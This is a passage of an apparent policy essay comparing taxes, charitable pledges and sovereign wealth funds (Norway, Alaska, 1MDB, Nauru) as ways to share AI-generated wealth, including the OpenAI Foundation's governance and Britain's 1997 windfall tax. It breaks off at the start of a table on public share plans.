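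Allocating the $1.34 billion would require 50 councils a year, with 2,500 members in total. The Foundation's board would still be legally responsible for the money, so it would have to keep the right to refuse grants that were unlawful or outside the charity's mission. If it could also refuse grants it merely disliked, the councils would only be giving advice.

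## Taxing AI profits and spending through public budgets

The simplest objection to pledges is that governments could tax AI profits instead. A legislature sets the tax, the treasury collects it, and elected representatives decide each year how to spend the money. Public auditors check the spending, and voters can replace the representatives at the next election. The table compares this approach with the OpenAI Foundation on the five powers over pledged money.

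| Power | Tax and public budget | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the asset | The treasury, which receives cash and soon spends it | The directors |
| Set the rate of spending | The legislature, every year | The directors |
| Choose recipients | The legislature and government agencies | The directors and their staff |
| Remove the decision-makers | Voters | The directors |
| Enforce the promise | The tax authority, which can seize a firm's assets | Mainly two state attorneys general |

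A tax authority can collect from a company that never agreed to pay, but it doesn't control how the money is spent. A taxpayer generally can't sue Congress for spending AI revenue on roads instead of on people who lost their jobs, whereas an attorney general can sue a charity that abandons its purpose. Voters also can't easily use elections to control spending, because they have to weigh a program they dislike against everything else a party proposes.

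### What happens to taxes when wages shrink

Governments in rich countries raise much of their money from wages, so if AI replaces workers, they could lose revenue just as more people need help. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* illustrates this with a worker who earns $100,000. In the United States, a single person on that salary generates about $28,500 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. Suppose an AI system does the same job for $40,000. The employer's profit rises by about $68,000, including its savings on payroll tax, and the 21% corporate tax on that is about $14,000. The AI company owes almost nothing on its $40,000 if it spends the money on chips and electricity. The government therefore collects about half as much, though it may get more later when shareholders receive dividends or sell their shares.

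The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood calculated how much a government could ever raise from wages. As Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public finance in the age of AI*, the maximum, as a share of national output, is

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

where *s* is the share of output that goes to workers and *ε* measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. The table assumes that *ε* is 0.5, so a 10% cut in take-home pay leads people to work about 5% less.

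| Workers' share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 29% | 87% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

American taxes come to about 25% of output. If workers' share of output fell below roughly 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much. The government might still collect more money than it does now, since 9.5% of an economy ten times larger would be nearly four times current revenue. But that would be a small share of output, and most of the gains would go to owners of capital.

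### First tax spending, then tax the machines

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages of AI progress. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. For this stage, they recommend relying mainly on a consumption tax, like Europe's value-added taxes. A constant tax on spending takes the same share of everyone's purchasing power, whether it comes from wages or savings, and doesn't reduce the reward for saving.

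They estimate that replacing all American taxes this way would require a tax of about 37.5% added to prices. Someone with $1 million could then buy about $727,000 of goods, as if the government had taken 27% of her wealth at the start and never taxed her again.

Taxes on spending usually fall hardest on poorer people, who spend most of what they earn. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that these taxes would still reduce inequality if they funded a basic income. Suppose 99 people in a town spend $30,000 a year each and one spends $3 million. A 10% tax raises $597,000, or $5,970 for each resident. Each of the 99 pays $3,000 in tax, for a net gain of $2,970. But the result reverses if the government spends the money on AI subsidies, so whether the tax is fair depends on how the legislature uses the revenue.

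A consumption tax also misses wealth that nobody spends. A founder worth $20 billion who spends $20 million a year would pay 37.5% on a thousandth of her fortune. This becomes the main problem in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, when AI systems produce nearly everything, their few owners already buy whatever they want, and almost all the profit goes into building more AI.

The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. This rate stays the same however productive AI is only because the model makes a convenient assumption about how much people value extra consumption. With a more realistic assumption and a 20% return on AI capital, the best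 rate is about 11%.

*Public finance in the age of AI* applies the 4% rule to nonprofits too. A charity that ran an advanced AI system for humanity would pass on about 4% of its resources each year and reinvest the rest. On the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, that would be about $6.7 billion a year. Christiano's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would raise the rate to about 9%, or $15 billion a year, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not have. The paper discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

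### Taxes on profits, share gains and AI use

A consumption tax would be hard to introduce in the United States, which has no national one. Most American proposals therefore start with companies and their owners. The corporate tax already exists, but according to Windfall Trust it raises only about 12% of tax revenue. Companies can also deduct much of what they invest. If a firm deducts the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, and also deducts interest on the loans that paid for it, the government can end up subsidising the investment. An AI developer that spends all its revenue on computing power could therefore owe little tax, as it would under a Windfall Clause.

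Economists generally prefer a tax on profits above the "normal return", the least that investors would accept for risking their money. Suppose the normal return is 8%, and a company is considering a $10 billion data centre that would earn 9%, or $900 million a year. A 50% tax on all the profit would leave 4.5%, so the company wouldn't build it. But a 50% tax on only the $100 million above the normal return would leave 8.5%, so the company would still build it. If the data centre earned 30% instead, this second tax would raise $1.1 billion a year and investors would still keep 19%.

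It is hard to know what return is normal. Many AI startups will fail, so part of the winner's 30% return compensates investors for the risk they took. The textbook solution is to let companies deduct investments immediately and to refund losses at the same rate that gains are taxed. The government would then send cheques to AI companies that fail, which few legislators would want to defend.

A capital gains tax falls on the founders themselves, but only when they sell shares. If Congress raised the top rate from 23.8% to 40.8%, the top rate on interest income, a founder who sold $1 billion of shares that had cost her nothing would owe $408 million instead of $238 million. More founders would probably avoid the tax by holding their shares until death. Others would give more away, because the higher rate would reduce the cost of giving $100 of shares from $41.20 to $24.20. A good deal of AI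 wealth could therefore go to foundations instead of public budgets.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has called for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, according to the Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*. In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would accept such a tax only on people's own use of AI. Taxing the tokens a laboratory uses to search for drugs, for example, would make the drugs more expensive to develop. They have the same objection to taxing computer chips and robots, and would mostly leave those taxes until the second stage. One argument for taxing robots earlier is that it might encourage companies to develop machines that help workers instead of replacing them, but this no longer works once labour is worth very little.

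Economists don't all agree that governments should tax AI more heavily than other capital. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models AI that lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to others. This makes it easier to redistribute income among workers, so the best policy in the model is to subsidise AI and tax older kinds of capital. The argument is reasonable as long as AI is replacing programmers while plumbers are still in demand, but it would be much weaker if robots could do plumbing too.

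The next table shows what each tax would need to raise the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion.

| Tax | What it would take to raise $167 billion |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax at 21% | $795 billion of taxable profit |
| 50% tax on profit above the normal return | $334 billion of such profit |
| Capital gains tax at 23.8% | Share sales with $702 billion of gains |
| 10% tax on sales of AI services | $1.67 trillion of sales, about 33 times OpenAI's yearly revenue |
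| Tax on everything Americans consume | A rate of about 0.8% |

A consumption tax of less than 1% would raise this much every year, whereas the Foundation can spend its present wealth only once. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that a special tax on AI would do far less than its supporters hope, and recommends strengthening taxes on capital income in general. Taxing capital income also avoids deciding which companies count as AI companies, when much of the profit may go to chipmakers, or to banks and law firms that use AI to replace staff.

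### Britain's windfall tax of 1997

Britain's 1997 tax on privatised utilities shows how quickly a government can tax a windfall. Conservative governments had sold the state's telephone, gas, water and electricity companies in the 1980s and 1990s. Labour argued that they had been sold too cheaply and promised in its 1997 manifesto to tax the gains. It won the election in May, introduced the tax in July, and had collected the second and final instalment by December 1998 (Hansard, 1999).

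The UK Parliament's *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* (1997) imposed a 23% tax on the windfalls of companies that the state had privatised. A company's windfall was its average yearly profit over up to four years after the sale, multiplied by nine, minus the sale price. If a water company made £100 million a year and the state had sold it for £500 million, its windfall was £400 million and it owed £92 million in tax.

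The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997) explained that nine was close to the lowest average ratio of share price to profit among the companies over the period. Simon Flowers, an analyst at NatWest Markets, complained that the formula didn't distinguish companies sold cheaply from those that had become more efficient. If a company was sold for a fair price of £900 million and then doubled its yearly profit from £100 million to £200 million, it would owe £207 million, the same as if the government had sold it for half its value.

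The tax raised £5.2 billion from more than 30 companies, exactly what the government had predicted, and Hansard confirms that the treasury collected all of it. The companies couldn't reduce their bills by changing their behaviour, because the tax depended on profits they had already reported. Chennells, in *The windfall tax*, judged such a tax efficient as long as investors believe the government won't repeat it. But Bond, Klemm and Simpson (2001), in *Labour and business taxes*, pointed out that investors who had bought cheap shares and quickly sold them kept their gains, while the cost fell on whoever held the shares when news of the tax reached the market.

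About half the money, £2.62 billion, was for the New Deal for Young People, which gave unemployed people aged 18 to 24 advice, training and subsidised work, according to Hansard (1998). Another £1.2 billion was for schools, and some of the rest helped lone parents and disabled people who wanted to work. Bond and colleagues thought the link between the tax and these programs was only notional. The government could have said the windfall tax paid for the army and other taxes paid for the New Deal without changing any taxes or spending.

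Britain's New Deal for Young People met its target of getting 250,000 young people into work in September 2000, but many of them would have found jobs anyway. The National Audit Office's report *The New Deal for Young People* (2002) estimated that the program had increased youth employment by only 8,000 to 20,000 in its first two years. Each additional person in work, of any age, cost the government between £5,000 and £8,000 a year after savings elsewhere in the budget. The auditors still thought the program had helped the economy. Their report illustrates an advantage of spending through public budgets, because it gave voters an independent figure far below the one ministers were celebrating. No public auditor has a duty to check whether the OpenAI Foundation's grants work.

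Britain's formula would collect nothing from Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion in its first week of public trading. The company would owe tax only if nine times its average annual profit exceeded that price, which would take profits of about $165 billion a year. It was making about $7 billion. The utilities owed tax because their first investors had paid too little for the profits that soon followed, but Anthropic's share price already includes profits that the company may never make.

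A tax on AI windfalls would therefore probably have to cover future profits, which would give companies time to avoid it. When Britain put an extra 25% tax on oil and gas profits in 2022, it also gave companies an 80% allowance for new investment to discourage them from cutting investment. According to the Institute for Government's *Windfall taxes*, this levy was still more likely to distort companies' decisions than the 1997 windfall tax.

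### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Leaders of both companies have endorsed higher taxes on businesses like theirs. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in a future where AI has permanently reduced the demand for workers on a large scale, governments could fund a universal basic income through "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Until then, he prefers measures like insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. He didn't suggest tax rates or say which companies were relevant. He would pay a higher capital gains tax on shares he sells, but not on the 80% he has pledged to give away, if he gives those shares to charity.

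OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposed relying more on capital-based revenue. Its options included "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", corporate income taxes, and measures aimed at lasting AI profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). OpenAI's reason, quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*, is that a shift from wages to profits could drain the payroll taxes that fund programs like Social Security. OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

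The company had been much more specific about a tax cut. In a letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the administration to work with Congress to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI servers and data centres (Lehane, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) puts the credit at 35%. The letter also described plans to invest more than $400 billion in OpenAI's Stargate data centres over three years. If all of that investment qualified, the credit would cost the public $140 billion, about the value of the Foundation's ordinary shares.

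The two requests are compatible, since a government could subsidise data centres now and tax the profits later. But the companies building the data centres would be certain to receive the subsidy, while the public would have to wait for a tax that nobody has drafted. OpenAI's support for higher taxes would be more convincing if it lobbied for a specific bill that set a tax rate.

### Speed, borders and voters

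Amodei warned that Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes completely. History partly supports him. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes the income tax and the value-added tax as sometimes late responses to major economic changes. Britain passed its tax quickly because one party had a large majority and had already promised the tax to voters. The US government can also act quickly in an emergency, as in March 2020, when Congress approved about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks. The government borrowed that money, though, and one that expects large AI revenue could also borrow until a tax is ready.

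Avoidance is a more serious problem, because an AI developer can move the ownership of its software to Ireland more easily than a water company can move its reservoirs. Even much less mobile businesses have won concessions. When Britain introduced a tax on industrial energy in 2001, worries about firms moving abroad led it to offer large energy users an 80% discount if they met efficiency targets. More than 140 countries have backed a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from the tax's main cross-border rules. Windfall Trust's proposal for a global corporate tax that rises with profits would need even more cooperation. Consumption taxes have another advantage here, because a single country can tax what its residents buy wherever the seller keeps its software.

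The hardest objection to answer is that taxes serve only one country's voters. Nearly all the tax from American AI companies would go to the American government, and countries without AI firms could tax little beyond their own residents' use of AI. A Congress that accepted deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025 is unlikely to send much AI revenue abroad. The OpenAI Foundation's directors answer to far fewer people than Congress does, but their mission covers people in every country.

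Unlike pledges, taxes bind firms that never promised anything, as the British utilities' case shows. A tax also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of pledging, because a generous developer's rivals have to pay too. Taxes are therefore the better way to raise large sums from the whole industry, while pledges are more useful for people whom public budgets leave out.

### What a pledge should do if a tax arrives

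Companies should settle in advance how a new tax will affect their pledges, because once the tax is in place they will have a strong reason to claim that they have already paid. Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year and has promised 10% of it to people around the world, and Congress then introduces a tax that costs the company $8 billion.

| Rule in the pledge | Paid to the US government | Paid under the pledge | Total |
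|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the tax from the pledge | $8 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Calculate the pledge on profit after the tax | $8 billion | $9.2 billion | $17.2 billion |
| Ignore the tax | $8 billion | $10 billion | $18 billion |

If the company could subtract the tax from its pledge, Congress could take most of the money pledged to the world for Americans at no extra cost to the company. Calculating the pledge on after-tax profit is a fairer compromise, because the company would have less to share but everyone else would still get nearly all of what it promised. The company could subtract the full tax only where the government passes the money on to the people the pledge was meant to help.

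A pledge of shares needs no such rule, because the tax lowers the value of the shares. If OpenAI owed a one-time tax of $10 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose about $2.6 billion. The Foundation's directors would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the tax, and should promise not to use its good works as an argument against the tax. The Foundation has also set aside $250 million for people going through economic change. If Congress used the tax revenue to support Americans who had lost their jobs, the Foundation could spend that money in countries where no AI company pays tax.

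## How sovereign wealth funds are governed and what they have achieved

A government that taxes a windfall can invest the money and spend only part of the return, as Norway and Alaska have done with oil revenue for decades. Malaysia and Nauru also set up public funds, but lost much of the money to theft or bad management.

### The jobs inside a fund

A sovereign wealth fund involves several jobs, and the well-run funds give them to different people.

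| Job | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the money | Taxes on oil companies and income from the state's own oil holdings | At least a quarter of the state's oil, gas and mining royalties |
| Own the fund | The finance ministry, for the state | The state |
| Invest the money | The central bank | A state corporation run by trustees |
| Set the rate of spending | Parliament, under a 3% guideline | The legislature, under a 5% limit |
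| Check the accounts | Auditors chosen by a council that parliament appoints | An outside accounting firm |
| Set ethical limits | The finance ministry, with advice from an ethics council | No comparable body |

Suppose a minister could choose the fund's investments, and a car factory in her district was about to close a month before an election. She could have the fund buy the factory and call it an investment, without asking parliament for a subsidy. If a central bank invests the money and has to follow a published index, she must ask for the subsidy openly. Auditing also has to be separate, because a manager who values his own investments can hide a loss for years.

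### Norway's fund and the 3% guideline

Norway set up its fund in 1990. At the end of September 2026 it was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian. Over half of the fund's value came from investment returns, not oil.

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, chooses the fund's investments and votes its shares without instructions from the finance ministry, as the Norwegian government's *GAPP Principle 6* explains. But the ministry decides how much risk to take, and the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance model* says that any decision with a material effect on risk must go to parliament first. The ministry also picks the index that the bank follows, and this index has explained more than 99% of the variation in the fund's return. If the fund has a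 terrible year, the main cause will probably be a level of risk that parliament accepted in advance, which makes it harder for politicians to blame the bank and demand control.

The spending guideline limits what the government takes from the fund each year to about 3% of the fund's value at the end of the previous year. That is roughly what the fund expects to earn after inflation, so in theory the government can spend this much forever without shrinking the fund. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the figure was 4% from 2001 and fell to 3% from the 2018 budget, when the ministry lowered its forecast of returns.

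The guideline is a political commitment, so parliament could ignore it in any budget. Parliament spent more than 3% of the fund during the pandemic but later returned to lower levels. The Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* puts spending at 2.6% of the fund in 2025 and 2.7% in 2026. For 2027, the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026)), and a budget deal in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026)), for a total of about 2.8% of the fund's September value.

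The guideline has become harder to manage as the fund has grown. By 2024 the fund was worth about 490% of mainland GDP, Norway's output without the oil industry, according to the IMF. If rising share prices increase the fund's value by 10%, the guideline permits extra spending worth about 1.5% of mainland GDP, even if the economy is already overheating. The IMF (2025) concluded that the guideline had served Norway well but that the country needed better protection against swings in the fund's returns and against spending that rises in good times.

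Under Norway's guideline, the OpenAI Foundation could spend $5.01 billion of its $167 billion in the first year. That is five times its first annual target, but much less than a private foundation would have to pay out.

### The ethics rules and the technology companies

Norway's parliament has given the fund two equally important ethical aims: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid investing in companies that contribute to serious ethical violations. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones the fund should drop. Norges Bank made the final decision, and both bodies published their reasons.

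The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice in that period. Some made nuclear weapons or tobacco, while others had used forced labour or destroyed rainforest. In seven cases, the Council advised exclusion but the bank only put the company under observation. The Council also reviewed excluded companies every year, and 20 of them became eligible for investment again.

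In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the company's bulldozers were being used in the Palestinian territories. The US government objected publicly. The Council was planning to look next at technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that the fund might have to sell its shares in these companies. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) reported that the seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reported that the holdings at risk were worth up to $230 billion.

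Parliament voted 85 to 17 on 4 November 2025 to change the rules. Three days later the finance ministry suspended new exclusions. The Council can still warn the bank about a company, and the bank can talk to the company, vote against its management or sell the shares for ordinary investment reasons. But the Council no longer publishes these warnings, so Norwegians can't tell when the bank has ignored one.

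Stoltenberg argued that an independent body shouldn't be able to force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies, because this would undermine a fund meant to own a bit of everything. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, replied that a big enough company could now "do whatever you want". Stoltenberg's concern about returns was reasonable, since a fund without those seven companies could do much better or worse than the market. But the Council could only recommend a sale, and Norges Bank had rejected its advice before. Parliament could have let the bank decide about Microsoft and defended the result. Instead, it changed the rules before anyone had made a recommendation, which suggests that the ethical limits were easiest to apply to companies the fund could sell with little effect on its returns.

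A nine-member committee reported on the rules in October 2026. It recommended giving Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee also proposed letting the fund invest in some companies that make nuclear weapons. Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the government needs to pass its budget, opposed this. The government will consult the public before making its own proposal, and the temporary rules apply until a new framework replaces them.

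The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about public control. Norwegians knew what their representatives had decided and could vote them out, but those representatives weakened an independent check as soon as it threatened a valuable investment.

### Alaska's protected principal

Alaska's voters created their fund by amending the state constitution in 1976. Legislators had quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million, as Jones and Marinescu (2022) recount in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, and residents wanted to keep some of the state's oil money out of legislators' reach. The fund started with a deposit of $734,000 in 1977 and was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026.

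Under the constitution, the state can invest the fund's principal, which consists mainly of the royalties paid into it, but can't spend it without another amendment. The fund's earnings go into a separate account, and the legislature can spend them by an ordinary majority vote. It can also move earnings into the principal to make up for inflation. In fiscal 2026, for the second year in a row, it moved nothing for this purpose, although Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that compensating for inflation would have taken an estimated $1.6 billion. The money is still in the fund, but a future legislature could spend it.

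A state law limits the yearly draw to 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. The 2026 draw was $3.8 billion, only about 4.1% of the fund's current value, because the average includes years when the fund was smaller. The draw supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, which legislators can spend as they choose.

Averaging makes a large difference to a new fund. The next table applies both rules to the OpenAI Foundation from 2026, assuming its assets stay at $167 billion and treating the small amounts it held before 2025 as zero.

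| Year | Norway's guideline | Alaska's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5.01 billion | $0 |
| 2027 | $5.01 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 2028 | $5.01 billion | $3.34 billion |
| 2029 | $5.01 billion | $5.01 billion |
| 2030 | $5.01 billion | $6.68 billion |
| 2031 | $5.01 billion | $8.35 billion |

Alaska's rule would give the Foundation several years to hire staff and find good projects. It would also protect grantees better from a crash. If OpenAI's value halved after 2031, Norway's formula would cut spending to about $2.5 billion the following year, though Norway normally spreads such changes over several years. Alaska's limit would fall by only a tenth, to about $7.5 billion, when the first bad year entered the average. But the rule would poorly suit a foundation that expects transformative AI within a few years, because it would delay most of the spending until after the need was greatest.

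### How the dividend became a political fight

Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal dividend from its Permanent Fund every year since 1982. For more than three decades, the state followed a formula in law that set the total at about half of the fund's average annual earnings over five years. The dividend reached $2,072 per person in 2015.

Then oil prices collapsed, leaving the state budget several billion dollars short. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, which cut each payment to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017 because the state constitution generally forbids setting aside revenue for a particular purpose. The dividend formula was therefore not binding, and legislators had to approve the money each year like any other spending.

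They have argued about it ever since. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger dividends, and the legislature has repeatedly needed extra sessions to finish its budget. The dividend was $992 in 2020. In 2022, when oil prices were high and most legislators faced an election, it was $3,284, including an energy payment. In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified for a $1,000 dividend plus $200 of energy relief, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

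Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, estimates that the old formula would have paid about $3,900. Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, treats the $2,700 difference as a tax that falls hardest on poorer families. For a family of four, the difference is $10,800, which is 18% of an income of $60,000 but less than 2% of an income of $600,000. But the full dividend would have cost about $2.3 billion, well over half of what the fund provides in a year. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so legislators would have had to cut schools and other services or introduce a tax.

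The constitution protected the principal throughout this fight, but the dividend had no comparable protection. A government that wants to guarantee citizens a share of AI wealth would need to protect the payments as well as the fund, because the dividend may otherwise be the easiest budget item to cut.

### Whether people worked less

Many people worry that regular cash payments discourage work. Alaska is a good place to test this because its payments are permanent and go to almost everyone. However, this broad coverage also means that researchers have no similar group of Alaskans who went without the money to use as a comparison.

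Jones and Marinescu used a method called synthetic control, which builds a comparison from other places. Using data from 1977 to 1981, before the dividend began, they searched for the mix of other states that most resembled Alaska in employment, age, education, industry and the share of women. For employment, the best mix combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They compared Alaska with this "synthetic Alaska" from 1982 to 2014. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they made 1,836 comparisons, repeating the exercise for every state and for many years in which no dividend had started.

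| Outcome | Estimated effect of the dividend | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | +0.1 percentage points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share of people working part-time | +1.8 percentage points | +0.4 to +3.2 |

The employment estimate is close to zero, and about 94% of the chance comparisons produced a bigger gap. Part-time work rose by 17% from a starting level of about 10% of the population, with the largest increase among married women. Some full-time workers probably cut their hours, but some people without jobs may also have taken part-time ones.

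Studies of lottery winners suggest that payments of this size should reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu favor the explanation that Alaskans spent their dividends locally, which created enough jobs in shops and restaurants to offset this fall. They found indirect support for this in employment, which held up in businesses that sell to local people but seemed to fall in those that sell elsewhere.

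The study is good evidence that the dividend did not cause employment to collapse, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the confidence interval includes the 1.7-point fall that the lottery studies predict. It also provides little evidence about payments large enough to live on, since the average family received about $3,900 a year. If transformative AI made most jobs scarce, a small fall in people's willingness to work would matter less.

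### How Malaysia and Nauru lost their money

Malaysia's government created 1MDB in 2009 to invest in economic development. Unlike Norway's fund, it had no surplus to invest and ran mostly on borrowed money. The US Department of Justice alleged that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. Prosecutors traced some of the money to a superyacht and to the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

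On paper, 1MDB had a board, managers and well-known auditors. But the finance ministry owned it, and Prime Minister Najib Razak was also finance minister. He chaired its advisory board, and the company's rules required his written approval for major decisions. He also led the government that was meant to investigate wrongdoing. The fund parted with two auditing firms that had asked awkward questions. When Malaysia's auditor general examined 1MDB, the government classified the report as an official secret.

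The auditors could not hold Najib to account, but voters removed his coalition in 2018, and a court convicted him two years later over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary. Goldman Sachs, which had arranged $6.5 billion of bonds for the fund, agreed to pay Malaysia $2.5 billion in cash. Taxpayers still had to help repay the fund's debts.

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, lost its money mostly through overspending and poor investments. It became independent in 1968 and grew rich from phosphate, a mineral used in fertiliser. The government put part of the income into a trust to support people after the phosphate ran out. The trust peaked around 1990 at more than A$1 billion, or roughly A$100,000 for each resident. If Nauru had withdrawn 3% a year, as Norway's spending rule allows, each resident could have received about A$3,000 a year indefinitely.

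No effective rule limited what Nauru's government could take from the trust, and the public had no reliable accounts showing how fast the money was disappearing. Ministers borrowed against the trust's properties to cover budget deficits and an expensive national airline. Nauru also financed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. By 2004 creditors had seized the main properties, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne, and almost nothing remained.

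Nauru started a new fund in 2015 with help from Australia and other donors. Outsiders sit on its governing committee, and the government can't withdraw anything for about 20 years. Nauru gave up some control over its money to get this protection. That might be a reasonable choice for a small country with few experienced officials.

### The Santiago Principles and the evidence on openness

In 2007 and 2008, state funds from Asia and the Gulf bought large stakes in struggling Western banks, and Western governments worried that the buyers had political motives. A group of funds, working with the IMF, responded by writing 24 voluntary standards, called the Santiago Principles after the city in Chile where they agreed on them. Under these principles, funds should separate the owner from the manager, publish their goals and their rules for withdrawals, have their accounts audited, and invest on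 financial grounds or disclose any other grounds they use.

Funds generally judge their own compliance. Norway says it has implemented Principle 6, which calls for a clear division of roles, and Principle 16, under which a fund should disclose how its manager is independent of its owner (Norwegian government's *GAPP Principle 16*). Both claims look fair, but no one can expel a country that rates itself too generously. The principles also leave open the hardest choices, which are how much to spend and who should benefit. A fund could comply whether it spent 1% or 10% a year, and whether the money went to everyone or only to the army.

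The OpenAI Foundation would struggle to meet Principle 6 because its directors do most of the jobs that the principle would separate, though the Foundation isn't a state fund.

Research gives some reason to keep politicians away from investment decisions. Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar found in 2013 that funds that politicians helped manage were much more likely to invest at home. These funds also tended to buy into industries whose share prices were already high and then fell. Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson found in 2015 that a company's share price rose when a state fund bought in, but by 2.67 percentage points less than when a comparable private investor did. The gap was larger when the fund took a seat on the company's board.

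The evidence on transparency is thinner. Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel found in 2011 that share prices reacted better to investments by more transparent funds. Those reactions measure investors' opinions of the funds rather than the funds' returns, which are hard to compare because secretive funds often don't publish them. Countries with open funds also tend to have honest officials and a free press, so results attributed to publishing accounts may come from those institutions instead. Transparency is still worth having because citizens can hardly object to the state of a fund without knowing how much is left, as was the case with Nauru's trust.

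### What an AI fund would have to do differently

Oil funds make a country's wealth less concentrated. Norway sells a resource that will run out and uses the cash to buy shares in thousands of companies abroad, so new oil revenue is diversified as soon as it is invested. A fund that received shares from AI developers would start with nearly all its money in a few companies in one industry. It would have to sell many of those shares to become as diversified as Norway's fund.

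Suppose a fund receives $167 billion of one AI company's shares and sells a tenth of the original shares each year to buy diversified investments. After five years, half of its money would be in those other investments if prices didn't change. If the AI company then lost half its value, the fund would lose 25% instead of 50%. Selling faster would reduce the risk further but might push down the share price.

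A good argument for selling AI shares slowly is that they may be worth the most when AI is replacing workers, so they could act as insurance for people who lose their jobs. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but most people will still have their wages. The insurance only works if the fund owns the companies that end up with the profits, which may be chipmakers or firms that don't exist yet. A broad holding across the industry would therefore be better insurance than a large stake in one developer.

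Ownership could also make a government less willing to regulate. Prospect notes that Norway still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic, and argues that a US government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong reason to protect those companies. Norway's handling of its fund's ethics rules supports this concern. Parliament changed the rules before the Council could recommend selling the fund's shares in seven technology companies, even though these made up only about 15% of its shareholdings.

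An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, adds that oil stays in the ground whoever owns it, while AI's value depends on firms continuing to innovate. Taking shares from developers, as a proposed US fund would, might discourage investors from backing future developers. This is less of a problem for shares that a company has already promised to give away or that a charity already owns.

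The Hoover essay also questions whether future governments would leave the money alone. In 1935 the US Congress planned a large reserve for Social Security, but it had largely abandoned the idea within four years. Canada has protected its national pension fund better. An independent process selects the directors, the law separates the fund's assets from the government's money, and changing the rules requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. The United States could copy Canada's way of selecting directors fairly easily, but it would need a constitutional amendment to stop a later Congress from changing the law that protected them.

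## Proposals to give the public shares in AI companies

In summer 2026, American politicians and AI executives discussed putting shares in AI companies into a fund for the public. OpenAI wants companies to donate the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to take half of every large AI company as a tax. The plans also differ in who would vote the shares and who would get the money.

| Plan | How the shares arrive | Who votes them | Who gets the money |
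|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | AI companies donate them, perhaps 5% each | Not settled | American citizens |
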